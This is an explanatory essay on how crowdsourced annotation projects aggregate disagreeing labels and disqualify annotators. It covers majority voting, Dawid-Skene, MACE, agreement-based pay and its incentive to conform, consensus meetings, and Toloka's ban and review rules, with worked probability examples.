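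Discussion can uncover a misread sentence, which a vote cannot, but it is slow. The researchers estimated that coding and adjudicating 72 tasks cost about €6,300 in staff time, or almost €90 per task. They kept 41 of 61 papers, dropping those where coders could not settle how many annotation tasks the paper contained and those they found too complex. The finished set therefore has fewer hard cases than the original sample. Adjudication suits questions that someone with more knowledge or time can resolve, but on matters of taste it replaces several people's preferences with those of the adjudicator or whoever argues most persistently.

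### When a majority is better than one person

The mathematical case for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 worked out when a jury's majority is more reliable than a single member. Suppose five annotators independently answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right with probability 0.7. The probability is 30.9% that exactly three are right, 36.0% that four are, and 16.8% that all five are, so the majority is right about 84% of the time, compared with 70% for one person.

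Adding annotators makes the majority more accurate only if each annotator is usually right. When each is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time. When each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time with five annotators and 10% with nine. Annotators might do this badly when a fluent response contains a mistake that only a specialist would notice. Most of them will prefer that response, and their agreement will make the wrong label look well supported.

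Condorcet's calculation also assumes that people make their mistakes independently. Suppose that annotators are right 80% of the time on four-fifths of the items, but only 30% of the time on the remaining fifth, where the worse response is misleadingly appealing. The average annotator is still right 70% of the time. A majority of five is right on 94% of the ordinary items and 16% of the misleading ones, which gives 79% overall. Adding annotators raises this to a peak of only about 81%, with 13 people. It then falls back towards 80%, because a larger group is more likely to choose wrongly on the misleading items.

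Careless people can share errors too. In an example from Toloka, annotators pick at least three matching categories out of twenty or report that the image did not load. Careful people will often choose slightly different combinations and form no majority, while people who click "not displayed" to save time all give the same answer. A majority rule will then score mostly the tasks where everyone said the image was missing, and it may reward those who never looked. Annotators who know that their scores depend on agreement may also start guessing what others will say, which makes their errors more alike.

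On a question of taste, Condorcet's result measures only how well a small group represents a larger one. If 60% of people prefer the long necklace answer, a majority of five randomly chosen people will prefer it 68% of the time. In the other 32% of cases, the label will favour the less popular answer by chance, and those who chose the more popular one will lose agreement points.

### Estimating reliability without a key

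A simple majority vote gives a specialist's answer the same weight as a random guess. A requester who knew how accurate each person was could weight their answers accordingly, but measuring accuracy seems to require an answer key. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate accuracy without one, using the example of doctors who assess the same patients.

One method of combining annotators' answers alternates between two steps, often starting with the majority answers as its first guesses. The first step treats the current guesses as correct and estimates how often each annotator makes each kind of error. The second uses those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to every item, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable. The method repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

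In the simplest version, each annotator has a single accuracy, a. On a two-way question where both answers start out equally likely, each vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by a / (1 − a). Someone who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds by 9, while someone who is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. One strong annotator therefore outweighs two weak ones, whose combined factor is 2.25. Someone who guesses at random has a factor of 1, so their vote doesn't affect the result.

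The full Dawid-Skene model gives each annotator a table of error rates, with a separate rate for each true answer. If an overcautious annotator calls many safe responses unsafe but never misses an unsafe one, the model can treat that person's "safe" answers as almost certainly correct. On questions that have a correct answer, this is a clear improvement on counting votes, and it can reduce the damage from spam without any gold questions.

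Problems arise when annotators disagree for a good reason. Suppose five equally careful people judge many comparisons, and each clicks the wrong button 10% of the time. On 60% of the pairs, they all have the same view of which response is better. They judge the other 40% by length, and three prefer the longer response while two prefer the shorter one. The order of the responses is random, so neither preference favours one side of the screen.

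The model's only input is the votes. Starting from the majority answers, the single-accuracy version first estimates accuracy at about 88% for the three people who like long answers and about 67% for the other two. It then gives the two less weight, so they lose more of the contested pairs and their estimated accuracy falls further. The estimates settle at about 90% and 59%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the model rates two careful people much closer to random guessing than to their equally careful colleagues.

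The model also becomes far too confident. When the three vote for the long response and the two vote for the short one, it gives the long response odds of more than 300 to 1, or about 99.7%, although the annotators split 60% to 40%. If length decided 60% of the pairs instead of 40%, the two annotators' estimated accuracy would fall below 50%, and the model would count their votes for the short response as evidence that the long one was better.

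MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), introduced in 2013, assumes that on each item an annotator either gives the true answer or spams, meaning they answer from a personal habit regardless of the item. It estimates an annotator's competence as the share of the time that they are not spamming. The assumption is reasonable for someone who always clicks the first option. However, the model can only represent someone with an unusual but considered view as spamming part of the time.

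CrowdTruth, a framework developed by Lora Aroyo, Chris Welty and colleagues, treats some disagreement as a sign that the item is ambiguous. It calculates a quality score for each annotator, item and possible answer, and these scores affect one another. Disagreeing on an item that divides everyone lowers an annotator's score less than disagreeing on a clear one. This reduces the penalty for being in the minority but doesn't remove it. On the necklace question, each person who chose the long answer agrees with two of the other four, while each person who chose the short answer agrees with only one.

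Estimating knowledge from agreement also has an older history in anthropology. In 1986 A. Kimball Romney, Susan Weller and William Batchelder set out cultural consensus theory, a method for working out what a community believes when the researcher doesn't know the answers. It estimates each person's "cultural competence" from how well they agree with others, then gives more weight to the answers of more competent people. The resulting "culturally correct" answer describes what the group believes, which may be false.

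Before using a cultural consensus model, the researcher tests whether the pattern of agreement points to a single shared set of answers. A common rule is that the strongest pattern should be at least three times as strong as the next. In the example above with two tastes, the ratio is less than two to one, so the researcher would learn that the group doesn't have one set of answers. Later versions of the theory can estimate separate answers for different subgroups. A requester who runs Dawid-Skene or MACE could apply the same test first, since it needs only the annotators' votes.

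### High agreement and correct answers

Requesters often hope that annotators who agree with one another are also right. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a process for recruiting Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who could reliably evaluate summaries. The process began with 200 workers who already had an approval rate of at least 99% and more than 1,000 approved tasks.

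The first stage taught the workers six criteria, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, and tested them on three documents. Despite their approval ratings, 62 of the 200 failed an attention check. Only 26 made no more than one mistake when graded against the researchers' answer key. The second stage asked these 26 to complete ten longer tasks, mainly to see who would finish, and 12 did. The process cost $514, or about $43 for each of the 12 workers who finished.

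Zhang and colleagues then asked the 12 selected workers to judge how much information pairs of summaries had in common. Eight finished the task, with an alpha of 0.534. The researchers also opened it to 276 workers who had not gone through the selection. These workers agreed far less, with an alpha of 0.080.

The researchers also tried to rescue the unselected workers' data after the fact. They ran MACE and kept only people whose estimated competence was above a threshold:

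| Minimum competence | Workers kept | Tasks still covered | Workers per task | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 30 of 30 | 20 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 | 19.2% | 30 of 30 | 2.4 | 0.380 |
| 0.6 | 15.9% | 27 of 30 | 1.9 | 0.472 |
| 0.7 | 7.6% | 18 of 30 | 1.2 | 0.754 |

The strictest filter gives the highest alpha in the study, but it leaves 12 of the 30 tasks without any answer and most of the others with only one. The rise in alpha is also partly circular, because MACE gives high competence scores to people who agree with others, so the people it keeps will tend to agree.

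To measure correctness, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 questions and compared each group's median score with an expert panel's. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one, the correlation was 0.03 for the selected workers, 0.10 for those who passed the MACE filter and 0.08 for a third group from CloudResearch, a service that supplies vetted workers. The selected workers and the CloudResearch group were recruited separately, and their scores correlated significantly with each other, but neither group showed clear agreement with the experts.

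This evidence against the workers is weaker than it looks. The 95% confidence interval for the selected group runs from −0.61 to 0.65, and the researchers say the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. An interval that wide would be expected from about ten data points, although they sampled 50 questions. The experts' alpha was only 0.52, but their scores had a correlation of 0.83 (interval 0.41 to 0.96) with those from GPT-4, then a new model, so the experts were not answering at random. Selection raised agreement, but the study does not establish whether it made the answers more correct. The researchers recommend adding a separate check for correctness.

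The experts in an earlier part of the study also agreed with each other less than the workers did. Three NLP researchers did the ten longer tasks, which asked how well a summary captured the most important information. The highest kappa between any two researchers was 0.268, compared with 0.55 between any two workers. Perhaps the researchers noticed more in the summaries and so had more to disagree about. Few requesters would replace the researchers with the workers because of those two numbers alone.

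The same study shows a good way to use a low agreement score. One worker in the second stage agreed much less with the others, so the researchers checked the record of when that person opened, scrolled through and scored each document. The worker had usually submitted the scores in less time than it takes to read the article, which was evidence of carelessness that disagreement alone could not provide. Without this person, the group's alpha rose from 0.396 to 0.454.

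### Which rules researchers use

The two surveys from 2026 show how researchers handle disagreement in practice. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers that used people to evaluate longer texts written by AI models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues covered a wider range of work and used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The table gives shares of all 284 papers in the first survey and of the 1,901 tasks from 2022 to 2025 in the second.

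| How the study settled disagreement | Mei and colleagues (papers) | Kunilovskaya and colleagues (tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No method reported | 71% | 75.6%, including simple averaging |
| Majority vote | 11% | 12.0% |
| Averaging | 7% | Not counted separately |
| Consensus discussion | 5% | 5.5% |
| Decision by an expert or third annotator | Not counted separately | 3.6% |
| Choosing one annotator's answer | 1% | Not counted separately |
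| Soft labels | Not counted separately | 0.6% |
| Weighted voting | Not counted separately | 0.1% |
| Other or mixed | 5% | 2.6% |

Among papers that reported a method, Mei and colleagues found that 38% used a majority vote, 24% averaged the answers and 17% used a consensus process. Rates of majority voting and consensus discussion were very similar in the two surveys, which is reassuring because one relied on human readers and the other on a language model. The large share without a method is harder to interpret because, in the second survey, it also includes tasks with a single annotator per item, where there was no disagreement to settle.

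Weighted voting, the category closest to the Dawid-Skene approach, appears in 2 of the 1,901 tasks. Researchers have had such models for decades, but in published NLP work they mostly count votes or don't say what they did. This may be partly because panels are small. Mei and colleagues found that the most common number of annotators was three, followed by two. It is hard to estimate anyone's reliability from so few people unless they label many of the same items, and a majority vote can't settle a disagreement between two annotators.

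Both surveys cover papers from computational linguistics conferences, and many of those papers use annotators to evaluate a finished model rather than to train one. Commercial vendors may rely more on weighted votes or senior reviewers, but their customers rarely publish enough detail to tell.

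## Why annotators give the answer they expect from others

Annotators who know that a requester scores them on agreement have a reason to consider what others will say, because their score rises when they match the majority, whether or not they believe the answer. On an easy question this makes no difference, because they expect others to give the answer they believe. However, an annotator who notices something that most people miss may expect the majority to give a different answer from the one they believe.

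### What an honest answer costs

Suppose five annotators compare responses A and B, and the requester counts an answer as correct if at least three of them choose it. One annotator finds a factual error in A, which is fluent and confident. She is 80% sure that B is better. But the error is easy to overlook, so she expects each of the other four to choose A independently with probability 0.7.

If she reports A, she joins the majority if at least two of the other four also choose A. The chance that none of them does is 0.3^4, or 0.8%, and the chance that exactly one does is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3^3, or 7.6%, so she is in the majority 92% of the time. If she reports B, she needs at least two of the others to choose B, which happens 35% of the time.

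Her 80% confidence in B does not affect this calculation. Even if she were 99% sure, A would still be the safer answer as long as she expected the others to miss the error.

Suppose that a fifth of her tasks are like this one and that she matches the majority on 90% of the rest. If she always answers honestly, her long-run agreement score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.35, or 79%. If she gives the expected answer on the contested tasks, her score is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.92, or 90%. A requester who removes everyone below 80% would therefore keep her if she conformed but eventually remove her if she answered honestly. Yet if her confidence is justified, her honest answers to the contested tasks are right 80% of the time, compared with 20% for her conforming answers.

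Platforms often judge people on far fewer answers. One example in Toloka's guide to its majority-vote rule uses up to ten answers and bans anyone who matches the majority on fewer than 65% of them, so someone with ten answers needs at least seven matches. The table compares that cutoff with one of 80% and includes a coin-flipper, assumed to match the majority on half of the ordinary tasks.

| Annotator | Long-run score | Fails a 65% cut (7 of 10 needed) | Fails an 80% cut (8 of 10 needed) |
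|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79% | 14% | 35% |
| Conforming | 90% | 1% | 6% |
| Coin-flipper | 53% | 78% | 92% |

The lower cutoff removes coin-flippers reasonably well without losing many honest annotators. Raising it to 80% catches a few more coin-flippers but more than doubles the number of honest annotators who fail. Toloka's other example, a 40% cutoff, would almost never remove an honest annotator but would let most coin-flippers stay.

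With gold questions, a longer window protects a good annotator from failing through bad luck. It doesn't protect this annotator, because her true score is below the cut. Over 100 answers, she fails an 80% cut about 55% of the time, while a conforming annotator almost never does.

Conformity also hides the problem from the requester. If each of the five annotators has a 30% chance of noticing the error and all of them answer honestly, at least one votes for B on 83% of such tasks. The requester could send those tasks to a reviewer. If everyone who notices the error reports A anyway, the vote is unanimous and the requester has no reason to send the task for review.

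The rule has an effect even when annotators aren't calculating. An annotator who says what she believes without thinking about her score still gets 79%. The cutoff then removes her more often than it removes colleagues who missed the error, so the annotators who remain are more likely to miss later errors.

### When the honest answer scores best

Economists and computer scientists call a payment for matching answers "output agreement". Its best-known use was the ESP game, which collected labels for more than 100 million images. Two players saw the same picture and scored points when they typed the same word. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, point out that a player who recognises a woodcock may still type "bird", because the other player may not know the species. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives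 a similar example with an Iberian lynx and calls such schemes disguised guessing games.

Waggoner and Chen prove that output agreement can reliably draw out common knowledge, meaning what all the players know, know that the others know, and so on. If one player can't tell dachshunds from other dogs, "dachshund" isn't common knowledge and "dog" is the safe answer. In a preference comparison, all the annotators can see that a response is long, polite and well formatted, and know that the others can see it too, but perhaps only one of them knows about an obscure factual error.

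The proof also shows that no payment scheme can guarantee anything more specific than common knowledge if the requester cannot verify answers and assumes nothing about what people know. Even common knowledge does not always emerge. If each player reasons about what the other will say, then about what the other expects them to say, both can end up reporting the less likely of two outcomes, even when both know it is almost certainly wrong.

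Honest answers do score best if annotators believe that other people see what they see. More precisely, according to Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014) in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, an annotator who arrives at answer x must think that another annotator is more likely to report x than any other answer. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the example of someone who observes x and believes there is a 0.7 chance that a colleague also observed x and a 0.3 chance that the colleague observed y. If a match pays 10 cents, reporting x earns 7 cents on average and reporting y earns 3 cents.

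In Faltings and colleagues' analysis, the 4-cent difference also makes careful work pay better than guessing, provided the annotator values the effort of finding the answer at less than 4 cents. This is an advantage of agreement scoring. *Learning to Incentivize* (Liu and Chen, 2016) studies how large the payment must be when some people find the effort more burdensome than others. But for the annotator who found the error in response A, the same 10-cent payment makes the honest answer worth 3 cents and the answer she believes is wrong worth 7.

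Her belief about the others could be mistaken. Lehmann notes that people may wrongly assume that most others share their opinion, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. An annotator with this bias will answer honestly under output agreement because she expects her honest answer to match the others'. That is good for the requester, but the annotator's score can still suffer if the others choose A.

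Annotators are also less likely to expect agreement when the answer they have in mind is rare. Faltings and colleagues imagine someone looking for animals in images that rarely contain cats. If she thinks she sees one but isn't certain, she may reasonably expect others to report no cat. Even when everyone answers honestly, the agreed answer is useful only if Condorcet's conditions hold, meaning that the majority is usually right and judgements are independent.

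### Why a high standard can slip

Annotators also have to turn a graded impression into one of a few answers. A response can seem slightly or very unsafe, for example, but the form may offer only "safe" and "unsafe". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that this can make schemes that pay annotators for agreeing unstable, even if impressions are accurate on average.

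In the main example, each annotator's impression is the item's quality plus some personal noise, and both vary around zero by the same typical amount. The requester asks everyone to report "high" if their impression is above a threshold and "low" otherwise. If the threshold is 0.1, someone whose impression is 0.11 should report "high". But a colleague's impression has only about a 48% chance of also being above 0.1, so "low" is slightly more likely to match the colleague's report.

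Part of any strong impression is personal noise, so in this model an annotator with an impression of x should expect a colleague's impression to be around x/2. If the requester sets a stricter bar of 1 for "high", about 24% of impressions pass. But only an annotator with an impression above 2 can expect a colleague's to be above 1, and two-thirds of the impressions that pass are below 2. Annotators with impressions between 1 and 2 would do better to report "low".

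Once some people do this, "low" becomes more common, which gives people with slightly stronger impressions a reason to switch too. Frongillo and colleagues describe a bar that rises from 0.1 to 0.13, then to 0.16, and keeps rising until everyone reports "low" regardless of the item. A bar that starts below zero falls until everyone reports "high". The bar stays in place only at exactly zero, and even then the smallest disturbance sets it moving.

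This is a mathematical result that leaves out fatigue, boredom and pride in the work. Real annotators may not see other people's answers often enough to adjust to them. Still, the drift needs no collusion and each step is small, so it could look like annotators gradually learning the standard. Requesters who want an unusually strict or lenient standard have the most reason to worry, because common opinion supports those standards least.

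### What happens when requesters pay for agreement

Several experiments suggest that agreement pay works better in practice than one might expect from this theory. The sociologist Aaron Shaw and the economists John Horton and Daniel Chen tested a range of incentives on paid workers who classified the content of a website. *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (Boing Boing, 2011) reports that social and psychological incentives had no measurable effect, but a few financial ones made a substantial difference. The two best were a penalty for disagreeing with other workers and the Bayesian truth serum, which is designed to favour answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted (Prelec, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, 2004).

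Faltings and colleagues describe a later experiment by Shih-Wen Huang and Wai-Tat Fu in which workers counted the nouns in a list of 30 English words. A bonus for matching one randomly chosen worker improved accuracy more than a bonus for matching a gold standard did.

Rao, Huang and Fu, in *What Will Others Choose?*, obtained a similar result with a harder task. In April 2013 they showed Mechanical Turk workers five photographs of the inside of a building and asked them to mark on a floor plan where each was taken. They told one group that pay depended on how close their answers were to the true location, and the other that it depended on how close they were to the majority's choice. Workers couldn't see one another's answers. After the researchers dropped people who gave almost identical answers throughout or placed the marker outside the building, 41 workers remained in the first group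 and 43 in the second.

The group paid for matching the majority was more accurate, and the difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001). This is surprising, since the other group had a direct reason to find the right place. The researchers suggest that the prospect of comparison may have deterred spammers, or may have made workers think harder about which clues other people would use. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations, and the significance test compared only five pairs of percentages, one for each photograph.

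The result was different for the hardest photograph, which showed an exit sign but none of the landmarks marked on the plan. The sign pointed towards an exit around the corner, but many workers thought the exit was right there. In both groups, the largest cluster of answers was in the wrong place, and it included a larger share of the workers who were paid for matching the majority than of the other group. They may well have expected others to notice the sign and rely on it.

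These findings come from labelling or very similar work, so they deserve more weight than a theorem about hypothetical annotators. But every task had a correct answer that ordinary people could find. Faltings and colleagues add that in the earlier experiments by Shaw's and Huang's teams, the possible answers were about equally common, so workers could not score well by giving the usual answer. None of the experiments paid people to agree on which of two good chatbot responses was better, a task where guessing the popular choice is more tempting.

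Forecasting results suggest that it matters whose answers people try to match. Lehmann describes a trial in which Ezra Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited through Prolific to three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. One group was told that they would earn most by predicting the forecasts of "superforecasters", people with a strong record. Their forecasts were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive for accuracy. The participants probably expected superforecasters to be close to the truth, so predicting their forecasts was nearly the same as predicting the truth. An annotator who has to match four strangers on a specialist question has less reason to expect their answers to be close to the truth.

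Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for paying people when nobody can verify their answers, and concluded that the evidence for them is sparse and mostly weak. Many are too complicated for participants to understand. Paying for agreement is simple enough for anyone to understand, but that also makes it easy to game.

### When annotators can see other answers

Some interfaces show annotators how others answered, so they don't have to guess. *Proceedings of the CSCW 2021 Workshop* (2021), a collection on bias in crowdsourced data, includes a checklist that warns requesters that this can influence workers' answers. In its example, a worker judging whether a product is relevant to a search for "paella pan" is more likely to say yes after seeing that most other workers did.

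Faltings and colleagues measured the effect of a similar hint. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a picture of a crowd. The correct number was 34. With no hint, the mean error was 1.07. When the researchers told workers in the instructions that earlier data showed an average of 60 devices per image, the mean error rose to 5.63. Few people copied the number 60, but their answers shifted towards it. Even a hint with the correct number raised the error, to 2.94.

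The hint described other images and did not reveal anyone's answer for the image being labelled, so the experiment is only indirect evidence of how visible votes affect annotators. It does show that a suggestion can shift a whole group's answers in the same direction.

Annotators can also make a group less reliable without wanting to conform. Suppose five annotators answer a two-way question one after another, and each would be right 70% of the time alone. Each sees the earlier answers and tries to be right. If the first two agree, the third should follow them even if his own view differs, because two judgements outweigh one, and the fourth and fifth should do the same. If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the third goes by his own view.

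| Five annotators, each right 70% of the time alone | Answer separately | See earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 84% | 82% |
| All five agree | 17% | 58% |
| Majority is right when all five agree | 99% | 84% |

When the five annotators have seen one another's answers, the majority is only slightly less accurate than when they answer separately, but unanimous votes are more than three times as common and much less reliable. A unanimous vote may then combine only two separate judgements instead of five. A requester who looked only at agreement would think the data had improved a great deal.

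*The Bandwagon Effect* (2022) offers similar evidence from outside labelling. It studies ratings by users who may follow the ratings already given, and finds that the effect mostly slows the average's approach to the right value without noticeably pushing ratings up or down overall. An item whose first few ratings happen to be too high or too low will keep attracting similar ratings for a while. These errors may balance across thousands of items, but that does not help a requester who collects three to five answers per item and needs each label to be right.

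*Self serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019), a psychology article whose title states its conclusion, explains why independence matters. When people guess the weight of an ox separately, and are as likely to guess too high as too low, their errors cancel out. Groupthink and emotional contagion can prevent this. The article is about group decisions in general, so it gives reason to worry about agreement scores but does not directly measure their effect.

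### Consensus meetings

A discussion lets annotators share their reasons as well as their answers. In the example with the factual error, each of five annotators has a 30% chance of noticing it. If they vote separately, the correct answer wins only 16% of the time. If they meet, and anyone who noticed the error can convince the rest by pointing it out, the group gets the right answer whenever at least one person noticed, which is 83% of the time.

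That best case for a meeting requires the others to be willing to change their minds. If those who noticed the error are in the minority and persuade the group only half the time, the group is right about 50% of the time. If the majority always prevails, the meeting does no better than the vote. These figures leave out the possibility that a confident person persuades everyone that a correct statement is wrong.

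Research teams often discuss only ties. For *SciTweets* (2022), a dataset of social media posts labelled by whether they concern science, four annotators judged every post. When three agreed and one did not, the majority won. When they split two against two, all four discussed the post, though only in the second stage of the project. Discussing only ties saves time, but it gives a lone dissenter no chance to explain. If four annotators each have a 30% chance of noticing an error, exactly two will notice it on 26% of tasks and only one will on 41%. Under a rule like this, the annotators would discuss the task in the first case, but in the second the other three would outvote the person who was right.

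Who is in the group may also matter. The four annotators for *SciTweets* were its two main co-authors, a doctoral student and a bachelor's student. There is no sign that anyone deferred to seniority, but a student might reasonably hesitate to tell the people who designed the categories that they had misapplied one. In a commercial project, annotators may also worry about seeming difficult or losing paid time. If a meeting can't end until everyone agrees, the person who minds the delay most has a reason to concede, whether or not their answer is better.

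Discussion can be useful even when it doesn't produce one answer. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes a project on hate speech in which annotators worked together and came to understand one another's perspectives better, and the researchers learned how each person interpreted the labels. The researchers also cite earlier work in which people with lived experience of a topic read texts about it differently from graduate students without that experience, a difference that a vote would record but not explain.

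Neither project tested whether discussion made labels more accurate. *SciTweets* reports an average kappa of 0.63, which measures agreement, and the hate-speech project looked for the sources of disagreement. The case here for consensus meetings in labelling therefore rests on a plausible mechanism, which works best when people can check the disputed point together. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), a survey of work on labelling online toxicity, distinguishes methods for resolving disagreement from those that treat it as useful information. A meeting that has to end in agreement belongs to the first group and, like adjudication, is a poor fit for questions of taste.

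### Votes on unfamiliar subjects

Annotators are more likely to rely on what others will think when they can't judge the answer themselves. One way to avoid this is to let them skip the task. GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm whose contractors rated answers from Google's Gemini models, restricted this option, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which relays a December 2024 TechCrunch report. The earlier guidelines told raters to skip a prompt if they lacked critical expertise, such as coding or mathematics. The new ones reportedly said, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge."

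Raters who lacked knowledge of a subject were to judge the parts they understood and note their lack of knowledge, instead of skipping the prompt. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that skipping was supposed to improve accuracy by passing the task to someone better qualified.

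Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. It said individual ratings do not directly affect its algorithms, but together they help the company measure how well its systems work. A spokesperson added that the new wording would not necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were told to assess only what they understood.

The consequences depend on how a requester combines the ratings. Suppose specialists choose the better response 90% of the time. Non-specialists might guess at random, or a fluent mistake might mislead them so that they are right only 30% of the time. If the requester takes a simple majority of five, its accuracy is:

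| Specialists among the five | Non-specialists right 50% of the time | Non-specialists right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 92% | 86% |
| 2 | 80% | 57% |
| 1 | 65% | 32% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% |

With one specialist and four people who find the wrong answer appealing, the majority is right 32% of the time. If those four skipped the task, the specialist alone would be right 90% of the time. Her agreement score would also suffer, because when she answers such tasks correctly, she would match the majority only 35% of the time. She is in the same position as the annotator who found the error in response A, because the requester filled the panel with people who could not have found it.

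Skipping also has drawbacks. Annotators might use it to avoid slow or difficult tasks, and a project may have no specialist available to take them. Someone who knows no medicine can also tell whether a medical answer ignores the question or is badly laid out. The requester could keep this feedback and use the note that GlobalLogic's raters had to add to disregard their votes on facts. That is easy when the form has separate ratings for accuracy and format. If raters only choose which response is better overall, a vote for the neater layout counts as much as a vote from someone who found the mistake.

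## How an annotator is disqualified

Annotators can also lose access to the work for skipping tasks. In an example from Toloka's documentation, a requester running an opinion poll imposes a five-day block on anyone who skips two pages of tasks in a row. Rejected work, very fast answers and low scores on gold questions or agreement can also lead to a block. The requester sets these limits in advance, and the platform applies them automatically.

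### The parts of a removal rule

A removal rule on Toloka consists of a condition and the action that follows when an annotator meets it. These examples, mostly from documentation dated 2023, show how much the limits vary:

| What the requester measures | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected work | Over 50% of reviewed answers rejected | 15-day block from the requester's tasks |
| Rejected work | Over 40% of the last 10 pages rejected | 10-day ban from the project |
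| Speed | At least 4 of 10 pages finished in under 3 seconds | 10-day ban from the project |
| Skipping, in a poll | 2 pages in a row | 5-day block from the requester's tasks |
| Skipping | 10 pages in a row | 10-day ban from the project |

As with gold questions, a percentage limit is less reliable when it is based on few answers. Suppose reviewers reject 20% of an annotator's work in the long run. Under a 50% limit like the one in Toloka's guide to manual review, she has a 10% chance of being blocked if the platform checks after three reviewed answers, but a 0.6% chance if it checks after ten.

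Small differences in a rule's wording can also change an annotator's chance of being banned. Toloka explains that its 40% rule bans an annotator once the requester has rejected 40% of the tasks, but the accompanying code requires more than 40%. With ten tasks, the same annotator has a 12% chance of a ban if four rejections are enough and a 3% chance if five are needed.

The three-second limit in Toloka's example catches only people who barely look at the page. The two necklace responses total 409 words, which most people need well over a minute to read. The limit therefore doesn't affect careful annotators, but a careless one can avoid it by waiting four seconds before clicking.

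Skipping rules are meant to disqualify people who pass over tasks in search of easier ones, but they can also disqualify someone who skips a page because she doesn't know the subject. If she skips one page in five at random, she will skip two in a row after about 30 pages on average. She will almost never skip ten in a row, the limit in Toloka's other example.

A Toloka rule takes effect only when all its conditions hold, but the rules work independently, so breaking any one can be enough to disqualify an annotator. The "Advanced" preset has four rules on conduct, covering gold questions, majority votes, speed and skipping, and two that limit how much one person can do. If a careful annotator has a 3% chance of accidentally breaking each of the four conduct rules, and the risks are independent, she has an 11% chance of breaking at least one.

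The mildest action is to lower an annotator's skill level, which requesters can use to filter people out of other jobs. A ban can last hours or days, or be permanent, and can cover one project or all of the requester's projects. Toloka recommends temporary bans so that requesters keep enough annotators for the work.

The Toloka platform also issues its own bans. The first ban from a project lasts three days, and later ones last longer. Suspicious activity on several projects leads to a ban from the whole platform, which annotators can have lifted by verifying their identity with documents and a selfie. Permanent bans are for gross violations. The company's examples include both using bots and "making lots of mistakes", so annotators who struggle with the work can receive the same penalty as those who cheat.

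Toloka considers a project healthy if requesters have banned fewer than 20% of its annotators, and warns that a higher share may mean the quality settings are wrong. *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019) removed annotators who failed more than 20% of the test questions and discarded their answers. This typically removed 5% to 10% of annotators in each part of the project, even though they had been recruited from a group of 600 people with good records. The remaining annotators still agreed very little about the quality of the arguments, with an average kappa of 0.12.

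### Finished work and pay

A ban doesn't automatically remove an annotator's earlier answers from the dataset. On Toloka, those answers stay unless the requester rejects them, excludes them from the download or has other people redo the tasks.

Pay depends on how the requester accepts work. Toloka's *Reviewing Performers' Responses* describes automatic acceptance, in which the requester pays annotators as soon as they submit an answer and can't recover the money, even if the answer is spam or otherwise useless. Under manual review, the requester pays only for accepted work, but an annotator can lose pay because of a reviewer's mistake.

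Toloka advises requesters to accept a page of several tasks if more answers are correct than incorrect, and otherwise to reject it. On a page of ten tasks, six correct answers earn full pay and five earn nothing. An annotator who gets 70% of answers right would go unpaid for about 15% of such pages.

Under the 2026 rules for Toloka's Annotators platform, a person who operates more than one account is permanently banned and loses the earnings from those accounts. Toloka can also freeze an account and its withdrawals if the annotator submits text taken directly from an automated tool.

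Requesters can also discard suspect data without banning anyone. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project in which people rated how offensive tweets were, in batches of 40 questions. Each batch had five checks: one question that told the annotator which answer to give, two repeated questions and two tweets with obvious ratings. The researchers discarded any batch with two or more failures, removing 12% of the data. Someone who passes each check 95% of the time would lose about 2% of their batches, compared with 23% if a single failure were enough.

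### Removals from a preference dataset

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes how Meta's researchers collected Community Alignment, a dataset of preference comparisons from 3,603 annotators in five countries. The team says it mainly tried to improve quality by giving more guidance, but it also removed more than 350 people who had failed several checks. That is about 9% or 10% of annotators, depending on whether the 3,603 include those removed.

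Every annotator began with a training phase of ten tasks, each a conversation with several turns. Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in this phase. In each test, only one response was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, the other responses might be a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. The team removed anyone who failed two or more tests.

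Ten tasks contain just under one attention test on average. If the tests appeared at random, only about a quarter of annotators would have seen two or more, so this rule alone could not have removed many people during one round of training.

The researchers also set a standard for whole groups. They divided annotators into queues of 500 people from one country and language, and a queue could begin the main collection only after its members had together passed at least 85% of their attention tests. Individuals did not have to reach 85%. If careful annotators pass 98% of the tests and people who click at random pass 25%, a queue could contain about 18% such people and still meet the standard.

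During training, annotators also had to justify their choice in writing at every turn. Meta's auditors and the vendor's managers rated a random sample of justifications from more than 1,000 conversations as high, medium or low quality, and at least 85% of the justifications in a queue had to be rated medium or high. In the main phase, the researchers asked for reasons on 28% of annotations and audited them in a similar way. They removed people who gave two or more low-quality reasons, copied and pasted feedback, or were suspected of using AI to write it.

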